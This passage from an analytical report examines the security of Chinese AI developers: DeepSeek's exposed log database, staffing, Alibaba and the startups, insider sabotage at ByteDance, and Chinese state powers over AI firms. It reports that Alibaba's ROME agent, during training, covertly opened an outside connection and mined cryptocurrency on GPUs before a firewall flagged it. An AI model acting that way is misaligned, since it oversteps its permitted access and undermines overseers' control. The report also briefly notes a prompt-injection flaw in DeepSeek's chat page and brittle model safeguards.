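Wiz began by listing DeepSeek's public web addresses and found about 30 subdomains, including those for the chatbot, the status page and the programming documentation. Most seemed harmless. The researchers then looked for unusual open ports. A port is a numbered channel through which a server accepts connections, and websites normally use ports 80 and 443. Two of DeepSeek's hosts, with names starting "dev" and "oauth2callback", also accepted connections on ports 8123 and 9000.

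Both ports led to a database running on ClickHouse, a free program that companies often use to store and analyze server logs. Wiz says it found the database within minutes. ClickHouse has a web page where users can type queries, and DeepSeek's copy let anyone use that page without logging in. The researchers used it to list the database's tables. One table, "log_stream", held more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6. The entries included chats in plain text, API keys, references to DeepSeek's internal services and the directory structure of its servers.

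The researchers did not know how to report the exposed database, so on January 29 they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess, according to WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data*. Nobody replied, but outsiders lost access to the database within half an hour. That was at least as fast as xAI's response to its first leaked key, measured from when GitGuardian reached xAI's security team.

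Other accounts of the timing differ slightly. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that the repair took less than an hour (Satter, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*). CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* puts the repair "within hours" and the discovery "earlier this month". Wiz's report does not date the discovery. According to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*, the rapid adoption of R1 prompted the search, so Wiz probably found the database between January 20 and January 29.

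How long the database was open is also unknown. If DeepSeek exposed it on January 6, the exposure lasted 23 days. But DeepSeek may have exposed it later, or exposed it earlier and deleted the older entries.

### What Wiz showed and what it inferred

Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration (listing what the database contained). Several of the most alarming statements about the case therefore describe what an attacker might have done.

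| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anyone could query the database without a password | Wiz did so |
| The logs contained chats and API keys | Wiz saw them |
| An outsider had full control of the database | Wiz concluded this from its unrestricted access to the query page; it does not report changing or deleting anything |
| An outsider could read passwords and other files on the server | This depends on DeepSeek's ClickHouse settings; Wiz did not try it |
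| An outsider could move on to DeepSeek's other systems | Wiz's researchers speculated about this to WIRED |
| An outsider could reach model weights or training systems | Wiz did not claim this |

The confirmed exposure was serious for users. The logs contained keys that, according to WIRED, customers used to identify themselves to DeepSeek's service, so a thief could have used the models at their expense. DeepSeek could replace the keys, but it had no way to take back any conversations that had been copied. The researchers saw only Chinese chats, though the database may have contained chats in other languages.

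The database probably held only part of DeepSeek's logs. A million entries over 23 days is about 43,000 a day, far fewer than a service that millions of people were joining would normally produce. But Wiz said "over" a million, so the true number may be higher.

Of the inferred attacks, reading files through the database comes closest to threatening model weights. It would have worked only on files that the database server could open, so an attacker would have needed to find the weights there, or login details for the machines that held them. Model weights don't need to be stored on a log server, and DeepSeek had already published R1's. The most valuable targets would have been unreleased models and training code, and Wiz reported no sign of either.

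### Whether anyone else found it first

Nobody is publicly known to have found the database before Wiz. Luttwak believed others had, because it was so easy to find. His colleague Nir Ohfeld told WIRED that such exposures usually sit in a neglected service and take hours to find, while this one was "at the front door". Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher who specializes in exposed databases and took no part in Wiz's work, also thought someone would "definitely" have found it quickly.

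All three were judging how easy the database was to find, and none had evidence that anyone had accessed it earlier. DeepSeek's connection records might show whether anyone had, but the company has not published them.

DeepSeek has not explained why the database was open. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* reports that ClickHouse's chief executive pointed out after the disclosure that ClickHouse refuses outside connections by default. Somebody must therefore have changed the settings. An employee may have done it for convenience, for example to read the logs from outside the office. InfoQ also mentions an X user's theory that intruders changed the settings during an attack on DeepSeek's service. No evidence supports this, and it seems unlikely because an intruder who could change the settings would have had little reason to let everyone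 else in.

### How much depends on Wiz alone

Nearly all of the finding, including the time of the repair, depends on Wiz's account. The news reports quote its researchers or its published account, and none describes a journalist or second security company examining the database. DeepSeek did not respond to WIRED or CyberScoop.

Wiz also had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells software that helps companies find this kind of mistake. Its report ends with an offer of a product demonstration. Google competes with DeepSeek, but it has owned Wiz only since March 2026, so its ownership cannot have influenced the original report.

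This interest is a reason to be careful with Wiz's broader claims, such as its warning of a "critical risk" to DeepSeek, but a weaker reason to doubt the discovery itself. Wiz published the hostnames, port numbers and table columns, which DeepSeek could easily have refuted if they were false. Wiz's choice of target is a bigger problem for comparing developers. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it had suddenly become famous, and its report contains no similar examination of other AI companies. The case shows that DeepSeek made a basic mistake, but not that its competitors were more careful.

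### A small company with millions of new users

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 within his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In late January 2025, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's and Google's app stores, and a company known mainly for research suddenly had to run a service for millions of people.

DeepSeek was also under attack at the time. It paused new sign-ups that week after what it called a "large-scale malicious attack", according to *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025). SC Media reported that the security company NSFOCUS counted two waves of attacks on the chat service, on January 20 and 25, and three on the programming interface between January 25 and 27. These were denial-of-service attacks, which send so much traffic to a service that real users cannot get through. NSFOCUS thought a professional team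 was responsible. Most of the traffic came from computers in the United States, Britain and Australia, but this does not identify the attackers, because such attacks often use hijacked computers.

Denial-of-service attacks could contribute to a database exposure only indirectly, by occupying engineers who, in a small company, may also be responsible for checking which servers are open to the internet. The sudden growth is only a partial explanation. The logs began two weeks before R1's release, so DeepSeek may have made the mistake while it was still fairly obscure.

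DeepSeek does not disclose its headcount, according to Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación*. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) puts its staff at fewer than 200 in February 2025 and only about 100 more by July 2026. Z.ai, another Chinese startup, had more than 800 by mid-2025. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's staff from September 2026 range from 300 to 500, according to 龙's *DeepSeek大扩招！一口气开放150个后端/服务端工程师岗位，“好多新东西需要搞”*.

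The Hoover Institution found 223 authors on DeepSeek's first five major papers and 356 when two more papers were included, with 31 people appearing on all seven. Even the first figure is higher than the company's estimated staff in early 2025. Either that estimate is too low or the authors include people who had left or worked elsewhere. If they do include such people, more people may know DeepSeek's methods than work there.

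The number of security staff at DeepSeek is not public. If 5.2 percent of its employees had worked on security, as at Anthropic in May 2025, a company of 200 would have had about ten security staff. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least four or five people working normal weeks, which would have taken up about half the team. DeepSeek may have had more security staff than this, or nobody working on security full-time.

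DeepSeek's job advertisements provide little evidence of a security team. In June 2026 the company announced that it would at least double every department. Liu (2026), in *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*, lists the seven categories of jobs it advertised. None is security, although the operations and maintenance staff may do some of that work. The Strategist did find a "Cybersecurity Special Project" in the advertisements. Engineers on the project would write attack code and train DeepSeek's models to find software flaws. DeepSeek could use such a model to test its own systems, but the advertisement does not mention protecting the company.

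TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reports that the head of one of the company's engineering teams advertised about 150 more openings in September. He said that data, users and training jobs were all increasing sharply and that the existing server systems could not keep up. Some of the new engineers will work on operating systems, virtualization and networks for the platform that runs DeepSeek's AI agents. These layers isolate programs from one another, so the work could improve security even though DeepSeek describes its purpose as reliability and efficiency. But rewriting many systems in a hurry could also leave another one exposed.

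Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to better security at DeepSeek now. The company raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, and closing an open port costs almost nothing. But it needs people whose job is to look for open ports, and it has not said whether it is hiring them.

### Later examinations

Before the exposed database was discovered, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found another familiar kind of application-layer mistake in DeepSeek's chat service. A short request could make the chat page run code in the user's browser, which an attacker could have used to take over an account. DeepSeek had fixed the flaw by December 9, 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024).

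Several later tests examined DeepSeek's models instead of its servers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This matters to programmers who use R1, including those who run it on their own computers, but it doesn't show how well DeepSeek protects its own systems. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) found that the safeguards of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were brittle against requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Those safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, and a company with weak ones could still guard its servers well.

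Governments have mostly asked what DeepSeek does with people's data. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Ireland's regulator made a similar request. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek at all, citing security and ethical concerns. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, counts at least eight government and regulator actions against DeepSeek between January 2025 and April 2026. The count includes both restrictions and reviews, so it doesn't show that eight authorities found a security flaw. A regulator may also object even if DeepSeek stores data securely, because the Chinese government might have access to it.

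DeepSeek has given outsiders little information to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it an F in the July 2026 edition, with a score of 0.47 out of 4.3. Of the nine developers, only Mistral scored lower. The index measures safety practices in general, and its reviewers relied largely on public information and a survey that DeepSeek did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

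## Security at China's large internet companies and its AI startups

DeepSeek's small staff is not typical of Chinese AI developers. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei run their own clouds and have spent years protecting online shops, messaging services, payments or telephone networks from criminals. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are startups with hundreds of employees, closer to DeepSeek in size. The large companies and the startups differ in security resources at least as much as Google and Anthropic do.

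### How Alibaba organizes security

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has to describe its cybersecurity to US regulators every year because its shares are listed in New York. Alibaba (2026) reported that the head of its Security Department has more than ten years of experience in the field. He oversees a team of cybersecurity and data security specialists that detects and remedies intrusions. He also sits on a committee of senior managers that reviews significant incidents and reports them to a board committee made up mostly of independent directors.

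Alibaba's security staff use AI to look for flaws and simulate attacks. Every employee takes a data security course each year, and app developers need an additional certificate before a product's release. Alibaba runs mostly on its own information systems and works with its few outside providers so that they meet its standards. Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance* says that the company carries out at least one internal and one external audit a year to check compliance. It also held nearly 1,900 awareness and training events on risk in the year to March 2026.

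These are the procedures of a large, mature company, and DeepSeek has published nothing comparable. But Alibaba's cybersecurity disclosure doesn't give the number of security staff or mention model weights. The company also told regulators that no cyber threat had materially affected it or was reasonably likely to, where "materially" means enough to matter to investors. Alibaba's revenue for the year was about 1,024 billion yuan ($148 billion), according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. The theft of an unreleased Qwen model could make no visible difference to a company of that size, so the statement is weak evidence that the weights are secure.

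Alibaba may also have less experience with payments than its reputation suggests. Alipay, the payment service that grew out of Alibaba's shops, belongs to Ant Group, a separate company in which Alibaba holds a minority stake. The two companies provide support services to each other, but counting Ant's security staff as Alibaba's would overstate the security resources available to the Qwen team.

### Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei

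Baidu filed its 2025 annual report with US regulators in March 2026 (Baidu, 2026). US rules require it to describe how it manages cyber risk and who oversees this, but not how many people do the work. Baidu's user numbers give a rough idea of what its security staff have to protect. The company reported with its annual results that its main app had 679 million monthly users in December 2025 and its Ernie chatbot had 202 million.

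Tencent's main listing is in Hong Kong, ByteDance is private, and Huawei belongs to its employees. None of them files the same US report, so outsiders know even less about how they organize security.

Their research laboratories are more visible. In 2016 Tencent's Keen Security Lab took control of a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away and reported the flaws to Tesla, which repaired them within about ten days. In 2021 an engineer on Alibaba's cloud security team found Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging program that left a large share of the world's servers open to attack. Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei also have security researchers. Like Google's Project Zero, these teams are better evidence that a company has skilled researchers than that its own systems are well protected. They could test the servers that hold their employers' models, but only if their employers assign them to do so.

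All five companies also sell cloud computing. Alibaba reported that its cloud division alone had revenue of $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The companies can therefore train models in data centers they control, and they can manage the layers that OpenAI leaves to Microsoft. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei design AI chips too. Huawei also makes much of the network equipment that connects the chips, which gives it more control over its hardware than most Western developers have.

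### Two teams around one model

In its AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with a "two-layered safety strategy", in which the team that develops Qwen works on the model's safety alongside the company's security team. A startup would find this division of labor hard to copy because the same few engineers may have to do both jobs.

An incident that Alibaba researchers described in December 2025 suggests that the second layer can work. They were training an AI agent called ROME on Alibaba's cloud when the cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious activity from their training servers. They first suspected an intruder or a wrong setting, but then found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Reviewers for the index thought Alibaba had "properly addressed" an incident in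 which an agent acted without permission, probably this one.

The alarm went off, unlike in several incidents at Western developers, but the agent was still able to open the connection. A thief who controlled the same server could have tried to send weights out the same way. If a firewall only raises an alarm, staff have to stop the transfer in time.

Alibaba's resources had little effect on its overall grade. It scored 0.87 out of 4.3 on the index, while Z.ai scored 0.88 with less than one hundredth of the staff. The index covers much more than security, so their similar scores do not mean that the two companies protect their model weights equally well.

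### Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that the company had revenue of $27.3 million and a net loss of $329 million in the first half of 2025. The loss came mainly from development costs, especially computing power. Z.ai planned to spend about 70 percent of the proceeds of its stock market listing on developing models and the rest on its platform, partnerships and day-to-day needs. Any of these categories could include security, but Z.ai has to fund it from the same money as chips.

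In July 2026 Z.ai tried to raise about another $4 billion by selling shares, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). It asked roughly 14 times its January listing price per share. A company that can raise that much can afford a good security team, but it still has to find the people and give them authority over its engineers.

Z.ai sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, and had more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025. It runs models in the cloud for some customers and installs them on other customers' computers, which puts copies of the weights in buildings that Z.ai does not guard. This hardly matters for models that Z.ai also publishes for download, but it does matter for versions that it keeps private or adapts with a customer's confidential data. But banks and public bodies tend to ask suppliers hard questions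 about security, which gives Z.ai a commercial reason to have good answers.

Z.ai is also the only Chinese company that answered the index's survey. It reported having a written emergency plan, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also said it had held at least one full drill in the past year and had tested withdrawing a model worldwide within 12 hours. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The questions concerned AI safety incidents, such as a model behaving dangerously, and withdrawing a model would not stop a thief from using stolen weights. Still, staff on duty at night for such incidents could also respond to a break-in.

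MiniMax earns most of its revenue from consumers outside China who subscribe to its apps, and it took in $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026). Users of one app, Talkie, chat with invented characters and may confide things they would tell nobody else. A leak of their chats, like the one at DeepSeek, could therefore harm MiniMax more than the loss of a model. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that the company planned to spend about 90 percent of the roughly $490 million from its listing on research and development.

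MiniMax trains its models on rented clouds, which have been one of the main reasons for its rising costs. Z.ai designs its computing systems with outside infrastructure partners. Alibaba is one of the largest investors in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, and according to press reports in 2024 it paid for part of its stake with credits for its own cloud. Of the four startups, only DeepSeek has trained its main models on its own clusters, which began as a project of its parent hedge fund. It therefore has to secure layers that a cloud company would otherwise look after, with a staff no larger than those of the other three.

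### Alibaba and MiniMax in numbers

Alibaba had 131,462 full-time employees in March 2026. MiniMax had 385 in September 2025, of whom nearly 74 percent worked in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The other 100 or so employees did everything else, including sales, finance and law.

The number of security staff at either company is not public, but two rough calculations suggest how many each could support. The first assumes that security staff make up 5.2 percent of each company's workforce, as they did at Anthropic in May 2025. The second assumes that each company spends an amount equal to 5 percent of its research and development budget on security staff, at $150,000 per person per year. The estimate of Alibaba's annual budget is four times the $2.7 billion that Zacks, an investment research company, reports for product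 development in the first quarter of 2026.

| | Alibaba | MiniMax | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 131,462 | 385 | 341 to 1 |
| Security staff at 5.2 percent of employees | About 6,800 | About 20 | 341 to 1 |
| Research and development budget | About $10.8 billion a year | $189 million (2024) | 57 to 1 |
| Security staff at 5 percent of that budget | 3,600 | 63 | 57 to 1 |

The gap in money is much smaller than the gap in people. MiniMax spends heavily on computing for a company of its size, so a modest share of its budget would pay for 63 security specialists. But they would make up a sixth of its staff, which a startup rushing to release models is unlikely to accept, so 20 is more realistic. The comparison understates MiniMax's budget because it uses a figure from 2024, and the company's spending has since increased.

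A security team of 20 could keep someone on watch around the clock, manage logins and revoke old keys. It probably couldn't also search for unknown flaws, screen employees for ties to foreign intelligence services and test its own defenses, all of which RAND expects at SL4. Alibaba could assign each of these tasks to a separate department.

However, most of Alibaba's security staff presumably protect its shops and its cloud. If 1 percent of the 6,800 protected Qwen, that would be 68 people, about three times MiniMax's entire security team rather than 341 times.

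### The ByteDance intern

Despite its large staff, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and developer of the Doubao models, suffered one of the best-known acts of sabotage at an AI developer. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company said he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. In June and July he had written and altered code to disrupt a research project's training runs.

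Rumors on Chinese social media put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and the work of more than 8,000 GPUs. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. It said that its commercial products and large language models were not affected, and that the intern had worked for a team in its advertising technology business. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Nearly all of this comes from ByteDance, which had reasons both to blame the intern and to play down the damage.

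Like the prompt changes at xAI, this was a failure of integrity. The intern had permission to run code on the training machines and could apparently change code his colleagues depended on without anyone's approval. The sabotage went on for weeks, perhaps because training runs can fail for many innocent reasons and engineers look for a bug before they suspect a colleague. Having a second person review each change would have made the sabotage harder.

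The case is weaker evidence about how well ByteDance protects its secrets. Someone who can alter the code that trains a model can usually also read that model's weights, so the intern could probably have copied the research model. But if ByteDance's account is accurate, he could not reach the training of its main language models. That would mean the company separated its projects well enough to contain one hostile insider, whereas Google failed to stop Ding from taking its documents.

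### Leaks at the large companies

ByteDance's other well-known failure also involved insiders. In December 2022 it admitted that employees had looked up the TikTok data of two journalists while trying to find out who was leaking company information to them. It dismissed four people who had worked on internal investigations and whose job was to protect the company's secrets.

Alibaba has had leaks of several kinds:

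- From November 2019 a software developer used a program to collect more than 1.1 billion pieces of user information, including phone numbers, from its Taobao shopping site. He continued for about eight months before Alibaba noticed and went to the police.
- Also in 2019, an employee of its cloud business passed customers' contact details to a partner company. The provincial regulator later found that this broke China's cybersecurity law.
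- In 2022 someone offered to sell a database of the Shanghai police, said to hold records on a billion people, for about $200,000. The police had stored it on Alibaba's cloud, and security researchers found that a page for managing it had been open to the internet without a password for over a year.

The Shanghai case closely resembles DeepSeek's exposed database, but it is less clear who was to blame, because the police may have made the mistake. Still, customers who rent from a large provider are partly paying it to notice such mistakes, and apparently nobody noticed this one for more than a year.

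Huawei's experience is the most relevant to theft by a state. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters and copied internal email and the source code of some products. Source code was among Huawei's most closely held secrets, as model weights are for an AI developer. Huawei was already one of the world's largest makers of network equipment, with far more engineers than any of today's Chinese AI startups. Its defenses may be much better now.

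None of these cases involved the weights of a language model, and most predate the current generation of models. The shorter records of startups such as MiniMax and Moonshot do not show that they are safer, because the large companies have hundreds of millions of users, many thousands of employees and long histories, and so have had more chances to leak something.

### How far the Western comparison holds

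Like Google, China's large internet companies have their own data centers and clouds, and security teams that existed long before their AI models. They also have the same difficulty isolating a model that many of their products use. Most of the startups, like OpenAI and Anthropic, rent computing power, often from competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, which owns part of it, and Moonshot has a similar relationship with Alibaba.

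The similarity is weakest for the smaller companies. In September 2026 Anthropic had nearly 14 times as many employees as MiniMax had a year earlier. That spring Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, a number equal to almost 40 percent of MiniMax's workforce. Anthropic can also ask more of its cloud providers, because it spends tens of billions of dollars with them and could take that business elsewhere. A startup that pays for its computing with credits from an investor has much less power to demand, for example, that the investor's staff be unable to read its weights.

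Alibaba is more like Google in its resources than in its public commitments on security. Google has published a security level for each dangerous ability, so outsiders can criticize it for choosing a low one. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek in late 2025, and this was still the case for all three in July 2026. Alibaba may protect its closed models as well as Google protects Gemini, but it has given outsiders no standard to judge it by.

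Chinese developers also work with a wider mix of chips, because US export controls limit what they can buy from Nvidia. Z.ai adapts its models to run on several kinds of chip and in several clouds. This makes it less dependent on any one supplier, but its engineers have to secure different software for each kind of chip. Western developers can use encrypted memory to keep model weights from a cloud provider's staff, but whether it is available depends on the chip, so a startup may have to choose between this protection and the computing power it can get.

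## The Chinese state as protector of AI developers and as claimant on them

A Chinese startup with twenty security staff also has the protection of a government that employs counter-espionage officers and border police and can impose security rules on the startup's suppliers. The same government can order the startup to help its intelligence services, so a developer that is hard for foreign spies to steal from can still be open to Chinese officials.

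### Security rules for every company

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets the basic duties. Its first amendment took effect on January 1, 2026. It increased fines, extended the law's effect outside China and added an article on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new article provides for state support for algorithms, training data and computing power, and for stronger "security supervision". It places no specific duty on AI developers and does not mention model weights.

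Article 23 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET (2026), sets out specific duties for all "network operators", a term that covers almost any company with an online service. A company has to put named people in charge of security, guard against intrusions, use measures such as backups and encryption, and keep its network logs for at least six months.

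The graded protection scheme determines how much a company must do, using five ranks based on the harm a successful attack would cause. At rank 1, an attack would hurt only individuals and organizations. At rank 3, it would threaten national security or severely threaten social order. At rank 5, it would pose an exceptionally severe threat to national security.

These ranks reflect how much harm a compromised system could cause, whereas RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a developer can keep out. A developer whose systems meet the requirements of rank 3 therefore does not necessarily reach SL3. A chat service with millions of users might get a higher rank than a research cluster that holds an unreleased model, even if a thief would prefer the model.

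A startup could adopt most of these measures without a law, but it could not impose rules on its cloud provider, data contractors and software suppliers. Such companies were the weak points in many of the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. Provincial officials who find a serious risk at a supplier can summon its head and require repairs, while a small customer can only complain or leave.

The fines are low for a well-funded company. An ordinary failure costs at most 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) if the company corrects it and no harm follows. A large-scale data leak can cost up to 2 million yuan (about $294,000), or 0.004 percent of the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June 2026. The responsible managers can also face personal fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000), which may matter more to them. No Chinese regulator has publicly announced a penalty for the database that DeepSeek left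 open in January 2025.

### Help that a startup could not buy

The government gives extra help to operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as telephone networks, power grids and banks. Officials test these operators' systems, organize drills, arrange the sharing of threat information and help restore services after an attack. The operators must run background checks on key staff and test their own networks at least once a year. The definition includes systems whose data, if leaked, could severely endanger national security, so the government could apply it to a leading AI developer, but it has not announced whether it has.

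A startup can hire a security company to run a drill, but not to monitor attacks across the country's telephone networks or check job applicants against an intelligence service's files. The SL5 Task Force left open whether private companies could keep out foreign spies without government vetting. The Chinese government could provide such vetting to any developer it considers important enough.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, also catches foreign spies. Article 7 of the Counterespionage Law gives all enterprises "the obligations to guard against and stop espionage" (*Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, English translation, China Daily, 2023). The US government's counterintelligence center warned American companies that the 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to almost any information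 or object that bears on national security (NCSC, 2023).

The wider definition of espionage worries foreign companies but may help Chinese AI developers. A startup's training methods are probably not state secrets, but the ministry could now treat stealing them as espionage. In the United States, by contrast, Linwei Ding's espionage convictions did not stand, for lack of evidence that he knowingly acted to benefit the Chinese government.

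The ministry can also look for foreign hackers inside Chinese networks. In October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the center that keeps China's official time. It said it had identified 42 hacking tools and helped the center cut off the attack. Outsiders cannot easily check this account, and the ministry has not published a similar one about an AI developer. If the account is accurate, the ministry could warn a startup about tools that no commercial security company has seen.

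The Data Security Law of 2021 gives developers legal protection against foreign governments. A company needs official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. If a US court ordered a Chinese developer to produce its training records, the developer could reply that Chinese law forbade it. The court might still penalize the developer, but it would have trouble getting the records.

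### Limits on travel

In 2025 Chinese authorities advised top AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some of them, including staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The government had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but applying them to employees of private companies was unusual. Officials decide whom to restrict based on people's importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

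In September China extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions. The number of people who need approval is unclear.

These limits mainly protect algorithmic insights, which engineers carry in their heads. A foreign competitor or intelligence service has fewer chances to meet an engineer who rarely leaves China, and an engineer whose family also needs approval will find it harder to emigrate. The limits protect model weights much less, because a hacker can attack a cluster from anywhere.

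No startup could buy this protection, and some might not want it, because travel limits make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. An engineer who leaves before he is important enough to be put on the list takes less knowledge with him, but China also loses the work he would have done later.

Under a separate regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026, the government can now ban citizens from leaving China if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (translation in Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans. Officials normally have to explain a ban in writing, but they may withhold the notice if it could affect national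 security, so an engineer might learn of his ban only at the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the regulation narrowly. They write that the government may not stop someone from leaving solely because of his occupation or employer, since there must also be a violation. They still advise AI research staff to be especially careful, because even a conversation abroad or remote access to a file might count as a technology transfer.

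If they are right, this regulation cannot be the legal basis for the approvals that Bloomberg describes, which seem to depend on a person's importance and not on anything he has done. The approvals may rest on a broader power in the 2012 exit and entry law or on informal pressure. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only from actual cases.

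### What the state can demand

Foreign governments most often cite the duty in the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires any organization or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law" (rough translation in *National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Tanner (2017) argues in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* that the law moved companies' duties from defense to offense. The earlier counter-espionage law mostly required them to help stop foreign spies, while the new one requires them to help China's own.

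| Legal basis | What the government can require | Publicly known use involving an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Help with intelligence work | No confirmed case involving model weights |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | "Technical support and assistance" for police and security agencies | No confirmed case involving model weights |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Cooperation when police or security agencies collect data | No confirmed case involving model weights |
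| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 51 and 58 | Cooperation with inspections; interviews with a company's head | Reported check on DeepSeek and Moonshot, 2026 |
| Vulnerability rule of 2021 | Reports on flaws in a company's products within 48 hours | A related penalty for Alibaba's cloud business, 2021 |

The provisions in the first three rows give the government a legal way to obtain almost anything a developer holds, including the weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the government has not done so, because Article 7 also requires people to keep intelligence work secret. The Future of Life Institute reports that the United States has accused leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. Even if the accusations are true, a company can supply software to an army without giving it the weights of an unreleased model.

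Inspections are better documented. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Gizmodo reported on September 23, 2026, that China's cyberspace regulator was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If so, the regulator would be using its power over developers to keep Chinese users' data from an American company.

Inspectors could learn a great deal about a developer's defenses, such as where it keeps its weights and which flaws it has not yet repaired. Under the Cybersecurity Law, they may use information from their security work only to safeguard cybersecurity (Article 32) and may not disclose trade secrets (Article 47). These limits should deter an inspector from selling a startup's secrets to a competitor, but they offer less protection against intelligence agencies, which can make their own demands under other laws.

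### The 48-hour rule

Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to report flaws in their products to the authorities "promptly". A rule that three government bodies issued in July 2021 gives makers of software and hardware two days after learning of a flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They also have to repair the flaw, but that may take weeks.

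In the meantime, the ministry knows about a weakness that attackers could use, and it shares reports with the police and the national computer emergency team. Officials can use the reports to warn other companies that run the same software, but an intelligence service that obtained them could use them to break into those companies. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to Chinese state groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws.

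For an AI developer, the most sensitive reports would concern the software that runs its models. Suppose a startup discovers on a Monday that a crafted request can make this software reveal files from the server. It has to tell the ministry by Wednesday, even if the repair takes more than three weeks after that. In the meantime, officials would know of a possible route to the weights. The startup can shorten that period by switching off the affected feature, but this may interrupt its service.

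The best-known penalty concerned the Log4Shell flaw. An Alibaba engineer found it in 2021 and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the affected program. The ministry learned of it from others about two weeks later and suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Alibaba had followed normal international practice by telling the people who could repair the flaw. The suspension was a clear warning to other companies, although it is debatable whether Alibaba broke the rule, since the two-day deadline applies to a product's maker.

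China also controls what people may publish about flaws and break-ins. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires such publications to follow national rules, and violators can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Wiz, an Israeli-founded company working outside China, could publish its discovery of DeepSeek's exposed database without worrying much about these rules, but a researcher in Shanghai who found a similar database at MiniMax would have reason to keep quiet. Chinese developers may therefore have had more security failures than the public record shows.

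### How far the duties reach

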